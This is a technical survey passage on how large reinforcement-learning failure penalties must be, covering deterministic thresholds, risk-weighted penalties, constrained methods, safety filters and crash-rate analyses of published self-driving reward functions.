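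## How large a failure penalty must be

If walking earns a robot a return of −10, it will prefer walking to falling immediately only if the penalty for falling is greater than 10. The robot's designer seldom knows that return before training, but may well know the limits on each step's reward. In a deterministic system, the designer can calculate a penalty that always works from those limits, the discount factor and the time a failure takes to unfold.

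### The last safe moment

A car heading for a pedestrian reaches a point after which even full braking can't prevent a collision. In the last state before that point, the controller can still choose between a policy that never fails and one that fails k steps later. Suppose each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and the failure gives a single reward of −P. A policy that never fails earns at least r_min at every step, so its return is at least

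r_min/(1−γ).

The failing policy earns at most r_max for k steps and then receives the penalty, which discounting multiplies by γ^k. Its return is at most

r_max(1−γ^k)/(1−γ) − γ^k P.

The safe policy is certain to score higher if

P > [r_max(1−γ^k) − r_min] / [(1−γ)γ^k].

The table gives this threshold for γ = 0.99.

| Steps until the failure (k) | Weight of the penalty after discounting | Threshold, rewards from 0 to 1 | Threshold, rewards from −1 to 0 |
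|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10.6 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 173 | 273 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 15,100 | 15,200 |

The penalty must be 100 larger in every row for the second range of rewards, −1 to 0. With these rewards, a controller that stays safe could receive −1 at every step forever, and a failure ends those losses, which is why some walking robots learn to fall. The threshold also rises with the delay k. Because the controller can choose how it fails, the designer has to set the penalty for the longest delay that the system allows.

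A smaller penalty may work, because the formula assumes the safe policy earns the minimum forever. If a safe policy can earn 0.5 per step, the threshold for a delay of 100 steps falls from 173 to 37, and for 10 steps the system needs no penalty. This is why a penalty of only 1 could be enough for the ITER-scale plasma controller. Even without a penalty, a failing policy would need at least 160 steps of perfect reward to match a policy that earns 0.8 per step.

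*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) proves the same condition for a system that stays in the failure state and receives −C at every later step. C must exceed (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max, where H is the longest delay. The discounted penalties sum to C/(1−γ), and substituting P for that sum gives the formula above. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 10 steps and rewards from 0 to 1, C only has to exceed 0.106.

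Their algorithm also learns a model of the system. Starting from states the robot has visited, it predicts the next 10 steps, so it can learn from many failures without the robot experiencing them. During training, it recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards so far. Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated robots, after removing the survival bonus from three of them. It earned similar or better returns than four safety methods that learn without a model, with a fraction of their failures. The 10 predicted steps should cover the true delay, which the researchers did not know, but the model's errors build up over longer sequences.

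The same argument can apply to a learner that has only a fixed set of recorded data. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses it to cap the critic's predictions for unsafe actions below those for safe ones.

### Why the delay matters most

Doubling the range of the rewards doubles the threshold. The delay k has a much stronger effect because the penalty is discounted by γ^k. At γ = 0.99, this factor halves every 69 steps, so for long delays, the threshold roughly doubles with each additional 69 steps.

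A delay helps the failing policy in two ways. Over 100 steps, the policy can collect rewards worth up to 63 after discounting. Discounting also reduces the penalty to 37 per cent of its original size, so the penalty must be 173 to cancel those rewards.

The delay is measured in decisions rather than seconds. If a car needs 2.5 seconds to stop, then at 10 decisions per second the delay is 25 steps and the threshold is about 29. At 100 decisions per second, with the same discount factor, the delay is 250 steps and the threshold is about 1,130. Speeding up a controller without changing γ may therefore make a sufficient penalty far too small.

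These guarantees all require bounded rewards. Without an upper bound, the reward for a step on the way to failure could outweigh any penalty the designer chose. Staying safe could also yield a lower return than failing if the rewards for ordinary steps had no lower bound. The unbounded penalties in ANYmal's walking reward cause this second problem. Applying a floor of zero to the reward before adding the failure penalty solves it by setting r_min to 0.

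### Safe value functions

Thomas and colleagues compare the worst safe policy with the best failing one. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) ask whether a penalty large enough to prevent failures also distorts the task. They start from the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some controller can avoid failure for ever. A robot standing on a shelf is in the kernel, but it leaves the kernel when it goes over the edge, before it hits the ground.

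The proof assumes a system without randomness, bounded rewards and an upper limit on the time between leaving the kernel and failing. Outside the kernel, every controller fails within that time, so raising the penalty lowers the best possible return there without limit. A safe controller that stays inside the kernel never receives the penalty, so its return doesn't change. A large enough finite penalty therefore makes leaving the kernel worse than staying, from any state in it.

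Above that penalty, every optimal controller stays in the kernel. Such a controller never receives the penalty, so raising the penalty further doesn't change its return, and it remains the best of the safe controllers. Even with a huge penalty, it will drive right up to the edge of the shelf if the rewards are highest there.

The shelf is one of Massiani and colleagues' worked examples. The robot receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, five units away. If it falls off the near end instead, it receives +1 per unit of time until it hits the ground. Without discounting, crossing the shelf gives a total reward of −5 and a fall lasting one unit gives +1, so the penalty for falling must exceed 6. The table compares this case with a controller whose rewards shrink by a factor of 2.7 per unit of time.

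| Duration of the fall | Threshold without discounting | Threshold with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 39 |
| 5 | 10 | 295 |

Discounting lowers the threshold when the fall is short, because much of the cost of crossing lies in the future. When the fall is long, the penalty itself lies in the future, so the threshold grows very quickly.

The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In a second example, a satellite has to hold its height with a small thruster, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor is only 0.6 per one-second step. If the satellite receives 1 for being at the right height with no vertical speed and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero is enough. If it receives 1 near the right height at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because a satellite that is already certain to crash can still collect rewards as it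 passes that height. With a reward that penalises speed and thrust, the penalty has to be 136, because a satellite may need both to avoid failure.

Massiani and colleagues advise designers to apply the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable, because a penalty that arrives sooner can be smaller. For instance, a walking robot's episode could end when the robot has tilted too far to recover, instead of when its body hits the ground.

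The assumption of a longest time to failure can fail in smooth mathematical models. For example, a pendulum that starts almost upright can take arbitrarily long to fall. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are unrealistic near the edge of the kernel. In some walking models, a robot may take infinitely many steps to fall, but calculations for similar models suggest that a robot able to avoid a fall can always stop within two steps.

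The proof also treats each state's value separately, but when a neural network predicts the values, an update that lowers its predictions outside the kernel can lower those inside as well. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

### When every policy carries some risk

A robot on a slippery floor may fall under any policy, so the designer can only hope that the penalty will make the learner choose the safest one.

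Suppose a careful policy fails in 1 per cent of episodes and a hasty one in 2 per cent, but the hasty one earns 10 more from the task. Without discounting, a penalty of size P costs the careful policy 0.01P on average and the hasty one 0.02P. The careful policy scores higher if P exceeds 10/0.01 = 1,000. If the careful policy fails in 1.9 per cent of episodes instead, P has to exceed 10/0.001 = 10,000. In general,

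P > difference in task return / difference in failure probability.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, turn this relationship into a formula for a whole environment. They consider tasks without discounting in which every episode ends, either in a safe state or an unsafe one. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible. Their formula uses two properties of the environment:

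- The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it.
- The controllability, C, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of a safe ending, measured from the starting state where it matters most. By their account, it is 1 in an environment without randomness where the agent can reach a safe ending, and it approaches 0 as chance takes over.

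The resulting reward for an unsafe ending is called the Minmax penalty. It must be lower than every ordinary reward, and its size, P, must exceed (r_max − r_min) × D/C. Here D is the maximum average episode length, and C is the smallest difference in risk between two policies. The product (r_max − r_min) × D is the most that two policies can differ in task return. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1 and D is 20 steps, the threshold is 22 when C = 1 but 440 when C = 0.05.

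Read literally, the definition of C gives 0 whenever two policies are equally safe, as with two safe routes to the same goal, so the comparison has to leave out such pairs. A penalty above the threshold makes the optimal policy safe, as the theorem states. A smaller penalty can also be enough, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that it always leaves the optimal policy unsafe. For example, an agent one step away from both a goal worth 1 and a pit worth 0 chooses the goal without any penalty, but the formula gives a penalty of 1.

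In many systems C is 0 because risk changes continuously. Suppose a robot crosses a slippery floor at speed v, earns a reward of 10v and falls with probability 0.01 + 0.1v². With a penalty of P for falling, its best speed is 50/P. With a penalty of 100 it moves at 0.5 and falls 3.5 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 1,000 it moves at 0.05 and falls 1.025 per cent of the time. No finite penalty reduces the risk to exactly 1 per cent, so the learner always accepts some extra failures in return for reward.

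Thomas and colleagues face the same difficulty when they outline an extension to random systems. The learner should prefer actions whose risk of failure can be kept below some level p. Their formula for C, the penalty per step, divides by qγ^H − p, where q is the least probability that a riskier action leads to failure within H steps. As they note, q can't exceed p, so the divisor is never positive and a larger penalty makes the condition harder to meet. This happens because the condition compares an action just below the limit with one just above it, and the two are almost equally dangerous, so a penalty hardly distinguishes them.

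Discounting is also a problem because it makes late failures count for less. Suppose one policy has an even chance of failing on the next step and otherwise never fails, while another is certain to fail after 200 steps. At γ = 0.99, the expected penalty is 0.495P for the first and 0.134P for the second, so raising P only increases the advantage of the policy that always fails. This can't happen in a deterministic system, because a safe policy's penalty there is 0. ROSARL's theorem avoids the problem by leaving out discounting.

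A penalty also cannot remove a risk that all policies share. If the safest policy fails in 1 per cent of episodes, there will be about ten failures in 1,000 episodes, however large P is. If every policy fails equally often, the penalty lowers all their returns by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

### Estimating the penalty during training

An agent can't easily measure the diameter or the controllability, since both depend on policies it will never try. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore estimate the penalty from the critic. The agent records the lowest and highest values the critic has predicted for any state. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest. If predictions have ranged from −3 to 7, the agent receives −10. The method works with any algorithm that has a critic and adds no setting to tune.

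This estimate takes C to be 1. In a random environment, accidents make up for part of the difference, because each one lowers the predicted values near the hazard, which widens the gap and raises the penalty. But if some states are certain to lead to failure on the next step, the penalty can keep growing for as long as training visits them. Such a state has a value of about −P. If the best state is worth 10, the next penalty is P + 10, which lowers the failing state's value and raises the penalty again.

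Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid world with lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one on a quarter of its moves. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew as the moves became more random.

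Their main test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. A simple robot earned rewards for approaching and reaching a goal among obstacles. The researchers made the task harder by ending the episode at the first collision, with a reward of −1. They compared four learners over 10 runs each, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Two used TRPO, a standard algorithm, one with only this fixed penalty and the other with the learned penalty. The other two, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, try to keep the expected cost of collisions below a limit, which the researchers set to 0.

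The three baselines earned similar, high returns but collided often. They had learned to take risky routes that collect reward quickly before a crash. With the learned penalty, the robot failed far less often and still reached its goals, but it took longer routes and earned a lower return. In a second environment with one large obstacle, adding random actions had little effect on failures or returns, averaged over 5 runs.

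This is good evidence against a fixed penalty of 1 in that task, but weaker evidence against constrained methods in general. Ending the episode at the first collision limits the episode's cost to 1, however many more collisions the policy would have caused, and this may have weakened the signal those methods learn from. ROSARL also treats all failures as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest weighting the penalty when some failures are worse than others, as hitting a baby is worse than breaking a vase. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, still uses the difference between the highest and lowest values as its penalty.

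### Why a larger penalty can slow learning

Massiani and colleagues prove that a larger penalty does no harm to the optimal policy, while Nangue Tasse and colleagues warn that it slows learning. Both are right. An optimal controller never fails, so the size of the penalty is irrelevant to it, but a controller that is still learning fails often, so the size affects its training.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the task can add at most 100 to the return. Suppose a new movement has a 1 per cent risk of failure at first, but practice would make it safe. A penalty of 173 lowers the expected return from trying it by about 1.7, while a penalty of 15,100 lowers it by 151, which is more than the task could ever add. With the larger penalty, the learner avoids the movement and so doesn't get the practice that would make it safe.

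The critic's values also become harder to learn accurately, because they now range from −15,100 to 100. An error of 1 per cent of that range is larger than any difference in task reward, so the critic can give the same value to two policies that never fail but differ greatly in skill.

Thomas and colleagues measured the effect by fixing C at several values. Larger values led to substantially fewer failures during training, but the robots took longer to reach high rewards. That trade-off could be worthwhile when training on real hardware, where each fall may break something, but it usually isn't in a simulator, where falls do no damage.

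Massiani and colleagues recommend the smallest sufficient penalty. This threshold is often impossible to calculate exactly, so it helps to lower it by ending episodes earlier in a failure, removing rewards that the system can collect once failure is unavoidable, or raising r_min.

### Capping the failure rate

A designer may find it easier to say how many failures are acceptable than how large the penalty for each should be. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set that limit directly, by maximising expected return while keeping an expected cost at or below a cap. If each failure ends the episode and incurs a cost of 1, a cap of 0.01 allows, on average, one failure per 100 episodes.

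The usual method subtracts λ times the cost from the return, where λ is called the multiplier. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the cap and lowers it when the cost is below. If each failure has a cost of 1, λ is a failure penalty that the algorithm adjusts, so nobody has to calculate a threshold.

However, the best policy under a cap is often a mixture. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which one action is safe and earns nothing, while the other earns a reward and leads to failure. The cap allows the risky action with probability 0.1. The optimal policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it is equally good, just as every mixture of two grid-world policies tied under one set of weights. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are a poor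 way to solve tasks that allow some risk.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), add the cost so far to the state and apply the penalty multiplier only to episodes that exceed the cap. The usual method subtracts λ times the cost in every episode.

Their example has three routes and a cap of 4 on the average cost. Two of the routes earn 8 and cost 5, and the third earns 3 and costs 3. The policy must take each route with a probability of at least 0.1.

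| Method | Score of an expensive route | Score of the cheap route | First λ that meets the cap, in steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual multiplier | 8 − 5λ | 3 − 3λ | 2.6 |
| Penalty only above the cap | 8 − 5λ | 3 | 1.1 |

The usual method needs a larger multiplier because it also penalises the cheap route. Both methods end with the same policy, which takes the cheap route 80 per cent of the time, earns 4 on average, and by these figures costs 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8). But the cap would allow a policy that takes the expensive routes on half of all trips and earns 5.5 on average. Neither method finds that policy, because the preference switches all at once from the expensive routes to the cheap one.

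Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ always brings the average cost below the cap, and give a lower bound for λ. The bound is the return that the strictest policy gives up divided by the slack left under the cap, so it has the same form as the threshold for random systems. Their algorithm starts with a high λ and cuts it by 5 per cent whenever all recent episodes have stayed within the cap. With different penalty formulas, the method can also limit the probability of exceeding the cap or the average size of the excess.

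A cap makes the most sense when failures can't be avoided altogether. It matches what the designer wants and adapts when the rewards change, whereas a fixed penalty may become too small. But a cap limits only the average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy a cap of 0.01 and still cause a disaster on its first day.

### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter leaves the reward unchanged and checks each action before the system carries it out. If the action could lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, the filter replaces it with a safe action. The collision network and recovery policy on the four-legged robot in the previous section worked in a similar way, though without a guarantee of safety.

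*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a safety filter need not reduce performance. Engineers have often assumed that it does, because a policy that knows nothing about the filter may keep attempting forbidden actions. The proof applies to a perfect filter, which keeps the system safe with certainty and never changes an action that is already safe. A learner trained with such a filter never fails, even early in training. If its algorithm would converge on an ordinary task, it also converges with the filter, and the final policy and filter together earn as much reward as the best safe policy.

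The safety part of this result does not depend on the rewards, the discount factor or the delay. In the earlier table, a failure 500 steps away needs a penalty of 15,100, but a perfect filter blocks the action that would make that failure inevitable. The theorem assumes bounded rewards only for its claims about learning.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task the car drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square wall. The first filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. The comparison also included CPO and the standard algorithm SAC. SAC's episodes ended at the first violation, with no further penalty.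 They ran each method five times.

The simulating filter had no violations. The neural filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. CPO had the most violations on the first task, within a training budget of 100,000 steps, and SAC had the most on the second, within 150,000. Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the baselines' returns. On the circling task, the simulating filter also led to faster learning and the highest return, probably because the car wasted no time on crashes.

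The car is a favourable case because it is safe when stationary, while a robot in mid-leap has no safe state it can easily return to. The simulating filter also needs an accurate simulator while the system is running. Calculating the safe states exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and a filter that underestimates the set of safe states will block useful actions.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reduces how much engineers have to verify. It proves safety only for a small region around a resting point, then trains a backup policy to reach that region quickly from as many states as possible. A final layer adjusts each action of the main policy so that the backup can still succeed. The method kept a simulated ten-dimensional quadrotor safe through an aerobatic loop in every test and outperformed all the baselines.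 Its guarantee holds only if the system has no randomness and the model of it is exact.

If every policy carries some risk of failure, a perfect filter does not exist, and the theorem of Oh and colleagues does not apply. A penalty can still favour safer policies, and a cap can limit the average failure rate. Neither needs an accurate model of the system, but with both, the agent learns from failures during training, so they suit a simulator better than a real machine.

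A filtered policy also depends on its filter for as long as it runs. During training the filter replaces every dangerous action, so the training data never include the consequences of those actions, and nothing trains the policy to stop proposing them. A system that has never failed could therefore fail at once if someone removes the filter to save computing time.

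## Self-driving cars: the crash rate that the weights accept

Every car driven on a public road has some risk of crashing, and only leaving it parked avoids that risk. In a deterministic system, a penalty can make the best policy avoid failure altogether, but not if the policy drives on public roads. So the weights determine how many crashes a given number of completed trips can outweigh.

Suppose a 10 km trip without a crash earns 10, a trip that ends in a crash earns −100, and staying parked earns 0. If the crash probability is q, driving has an expected return of 10(1 − q) − 100q, which is zero when q is 1/11. At any lower crash probability, such as one trip in twelve, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked.

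If the critic has trouble with such a wide range of returns, an engineer might limit the penalty to −50 to stabilise training. This would raise the break-even crash probability from 1 in 11 to 1 in 6, setting a new safety standard that nobody had discussed.

### Comparing a crash with staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied this kind of test to published research. They surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, often by writing to the researchers for missing details. They also proposed eight "sanity checks" for a reward function. Five of them find definite faults:

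- The reward encourages particular methods of driving as well as good outcomes.
- It ranks two trips in an order that people would clearly reject.
- It accepts more risk than people would.
- It contains a loophole that a learner can exploit.
- It leaves out an outcome that matters.

The other three are warning signs: two terms that measure the same thing, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

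For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. For the third, they added a successful trip and calculated the indifference point, the probability of success, p, at which driving and parking have the same expected return. They converted this into a distance:

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

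The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half-trip before the crash. In the example above, the break-even distance is 105 km per crash with a penalty of 100, and 55 km with a penalty of 50.

Knox and colleagues could test nine of the ten reward functions, because collisions appeared impossible in the tenth task. The table gives their estimates of the undiscounted returns for five of these nine. CARLA is a widely used driving simulator, CIRL is a system that learned city driving in CARLA, and LeTS-Drive steers a car through crowds.

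| Reward function | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Successful trip | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | Driving always wins |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | Driving always wins |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | Driving always wins |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |

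(The paper prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but its formula and final result both correspond to −2,342.)

Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for driving and crashing than for staying parked, so driving would score higher even if every trip ended in a crash. CIRL subtracts 100 for hitting another vehicle but adds 60 per step at 60 km/h, so a fifth of a second of driving offsets the penalty. CARLA's original reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for wrecking the car.

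The other two functions passed the second check but failed the third. The intersection reward breaks even at about five successful crossings per crash, and the LeTS-Drive reward at about 25 successful trips per crash. Knox and colleagues compared these results with police-reported crashes in the United States. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, driving would beat parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. That comparison implies that the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km per crash. Knox and colleagues assumed that alcohol raises the crash risk 37-fold, so a sober driver of the same age would drive about 75,000 km per crash. To set the break-even point at those distances, the penalty in the 10 km example would have to be about 2,000 or 75,000, respectively.

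The estimates depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, and one of the seven functions came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Rewards that seem unrelated to safety also affect the result. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, a parked car loses 0.1 per step, and Knox and colleagues counted this loss for 120 seconds. Counting only 60 seconds would have raised the break-even distance from 1.02 km to 3.2 km. But no plausible change of this kind would close a 2,000-fold gap.

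### Careful driving under a lenient reward

A low break-even distance does not mean the trained car will crash that often. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars in a simulation of the Estonian city of Tartu, with one policy controlling all the moving cars. A car receives 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. A collision subtracts C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second), where C is at most 1. With C = 1, a car travelling at 10 m/s receives 2 for a trip of eight waypoints, or −1 if it crashes halfway, ignoring very small terms. By Knox and colleagues' method, driving breaks even with parking at one crash every 400 metres.

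Yet Gigaflow, the 2025 system whose reward Sisask and colleagues followed, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The indifference point compares driving only with parking, but a car usually has better options. If it can avoid a collision by braking for a second, it loses very little reward compared with crashing. The accepted crash rate matters when extra safety would lose the car a lot of reward, for example by requiring a long wait or a much lower speed.

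In the Tartu experiment, each car received its own random collision penalty weight, C, between 0 and 1, which the policy could observe. About a tenth of the cars had a C below 0.1, so about 19 per cent of random pairs would include one, but 49 per cent of collisions did. The other car's C made little difference, perhaps because a car with a high C has limited ability to avoid one with a low C. A separate weight set the penalty for hitting the edge of the road. Cars with very low weights hit it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 brought no further improvement.

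By the parking test, some recent reward functions still favour driving at very high crash risks. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the reward is +25 for a successful trip, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these rewards alone, driving has a higher expected reward than parking until the chance of hitting a vehicle reaches 71 per cent, or 63 per cent for a pedestrian. Judging by the title, the system may have other protections besides the reward.

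*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) avoids ranking a crash above parking by changing how the penalty enters the return. The program scores 3.2 seconds of driving at a time, and a collision replaces the whole score with −5, so good driving before the impact can't offset the penalty, whereas it did in seven of the rewards Knox and colleagues tested. The accepted risk of a crash can still be high. If a perfect step earns 1, a perfect segment is worth 27.5 and the discounted future after it is worth up to another 72.5. A crash forfeits both. A car that could park for this segment and drive perfectly afterwards would still have a higher expected return from driving now unless the risk of a crash exceeded 26 per cent.

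### Why designers keep the penalty small

An untrained car crashes often, so a large collision penalty can teach it not to drive at all. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two earlier systems whose only reward term was a penalty for collisions. Both learned to drive at close to zero speed because nothing rewarded moving. Another reward added terms for smooth driving, but its large safety penalties often made the car too cautious.

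Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but object to making the task definition itself lenient, because a penalty that suits a policy early in training becomes too small as the policy improves. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or gradually raising the collision weight during training until it reflects real safety standards.

*CORAL* (2026) uses a schedule of this kind. The penalty for running a red light starts in the second of several training stages and increases gradually. The reward for reaching the goal on a standard route also grows, from 140 in stage 1 to 180 in stage 2. The accepted crash rate depends on the ratio of the goal reward to the collision penalty, so it can rise from one stage to the next unless the penalty grows at least as fast as the reward.

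### Rewarding good habits

Designers often add shaping terms, which reward behaviour that usually leads to good results. Knox and colleagues found them in at least 13 of the 19 publications. Some reward staying near the centre of the lane or keeping away from other vehicles, and others penalise changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. These habits are often useful, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the car always tried to stay in the middle of the track, even where another line was faster.

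Fuel cost and shaping terms can both conflict with safety, but the owner cares about fuel cost itself. If the weights are right, spending more fuel to avoid a crash raises the total value of the trip. A shaping term might reward the car for staying in the centre of its lane, which nobody wants for its own sake, so any safety or speed that the car gives up for it is a loss. Some shaping methods guarantee that the added terms don't change which policies are best. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of these discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

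Learning may not start without shaping, because a car rewarded only on arrival may never arrive by chance. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained the car on each traffic rule separately, which removed the need to weigh the rules against each other, but still had to add a reward for progress. Without that reward, the expected return fell as the car approached its destination, because fewer steps remained in which to earn anything. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) also uses a progress reward to guide cars early in training. It divides progress by speed, so that fast cars don't earn more just by covering more ground, and clips the result for stability.

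Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, tested whether a car can learn without most of these terms. Their reward for each step is

percentage of the route completed × soft penalty factors − final penalty.

Each soft factor is normally 1 and falls below 1 when the car breaks a lesser rule, such as a speed limit. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point. A whole route is worth 100 points however long it takes, so a car can't accumulate unlimited reward by waiting or driving in circles.

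They compared it with the shaped reward of Roach, an earlier driving system, which adds separate terms for the right speed, position and direction. They trained each version with the same learning algorithm at two mini-batch sizes, where the size is the number of recorded steps that the program averages for each update. The results are driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs.

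| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped (Roach) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple (CaRL) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The shaped reward did better at the usual batch size, but the simple reward did better with larger batches. Under the shaped reward, cars on many routes then learned not to drive, because a stationary car in the right place still earned points for position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more data removes the random variation that would otherwise help the learner abandon this behaviour. Larger batches also make it practical to train on much more data. Training with the simple reward for 300 million steps at a batch size of 16,384 produced a score of 64.

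The shaped reward also had a loophole. The car earned reward for standing still at a red light, and lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars therefore learned to wait through the green light to collect the reward for the next red one. In most training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still approached green lights unusually slowly.

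The simple reward is lenient by the parking test, because a car that crashes halfway earns about 49 points and a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small on purpose, so that driving would not score worse than staying parked. Most of the deterrent comes from the points the car can no longer earn on the rest of the route, so it shrinks as the car advances. Without discounting, a crash at the start loses 101 points, but one with 5 per cent of the route left loses only 6.

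Measuring progress as a percentage has another weakness, which Knox and colleagues illustrate with two taxi services. One always drops its passengers off halfway to their destination, while the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50 per cent progress, but most passengers would prefer the second.

A simpler reward also leaves more outcomes to chance. Sisask and colleagues gave no reward for stopping at stop signs or letting pedestrians cross, and in their tests the car let a waiting pedestrian cross in only 39 per cent of cases. Hiding the give-way lines changed the car's yielding in just 1 of 63 scenarios, so it had probably never learned what the lines meant. The reward did penalise crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In 16 per cent of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected,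 the car drove round the line through the oncoming lane. They suggest also penalising driving through the intersection while the light is red.

### Weights chosen by trial and error

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the weights in a summed reward by trial and error, as the reservoir engineers did. Knox and colleagues warn that such weights may suit only the algorithm and training time used in the tests. A comparison between algorithms then favours the one used during tuning. They consider trial and error appropriate for separate shaping terms, or when watching the car changes the designer's view of good driving.

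*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports the same habit outside driving. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small grid world. The agent should be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and the food and water are in different corners. Participants chose one reward for each combination of hunger and thirst.

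A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have been enough for any of the available algorithms. Nevertheless, 97 per cent of participants added shaping, and 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. One participant chose these values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
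| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step without risking thirst on the way to the food. Most participants (83 per cent) chose rewards by ranking how good each state seemed, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. The driving rewards contain a similar mistake. A trip has hundreds of steps, so a reward of 60 per step can add up to far more than the penalty of 100 for a collision.

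Booth and colleagues also checked whether participants had tuned their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Twenty-two people tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger during training with one of these algorithms, and submitted one that produced about 1,000. Some may simply have chosen badly in a session that lasted only an hour.

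In a larger computer experiment that did not depend on anyone's judgement, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. All of this evidence comes from one small task, but a driving reward has more terms and so more ways to go wrong.

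### Varying one weight

Instead of adjusting a weight until the behaviour looks right, a designer can train a policy at each of many values and compare the results. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, did this for four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The reward at each step was

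(1 − α) × task reward + α × number of constraints satisfied.

Three constraints limited the cart's position, its acceleration and the speed of the pole near the top. The walking robots had four or five constraints each, such as limits on joint angles and the force on the feet. The researchers varied α between 0 and 1 with two learning algorithms, training each for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds. For each task, they plotted the task reward and the satisfied constraints against α, along with the number of violations of each constraint.

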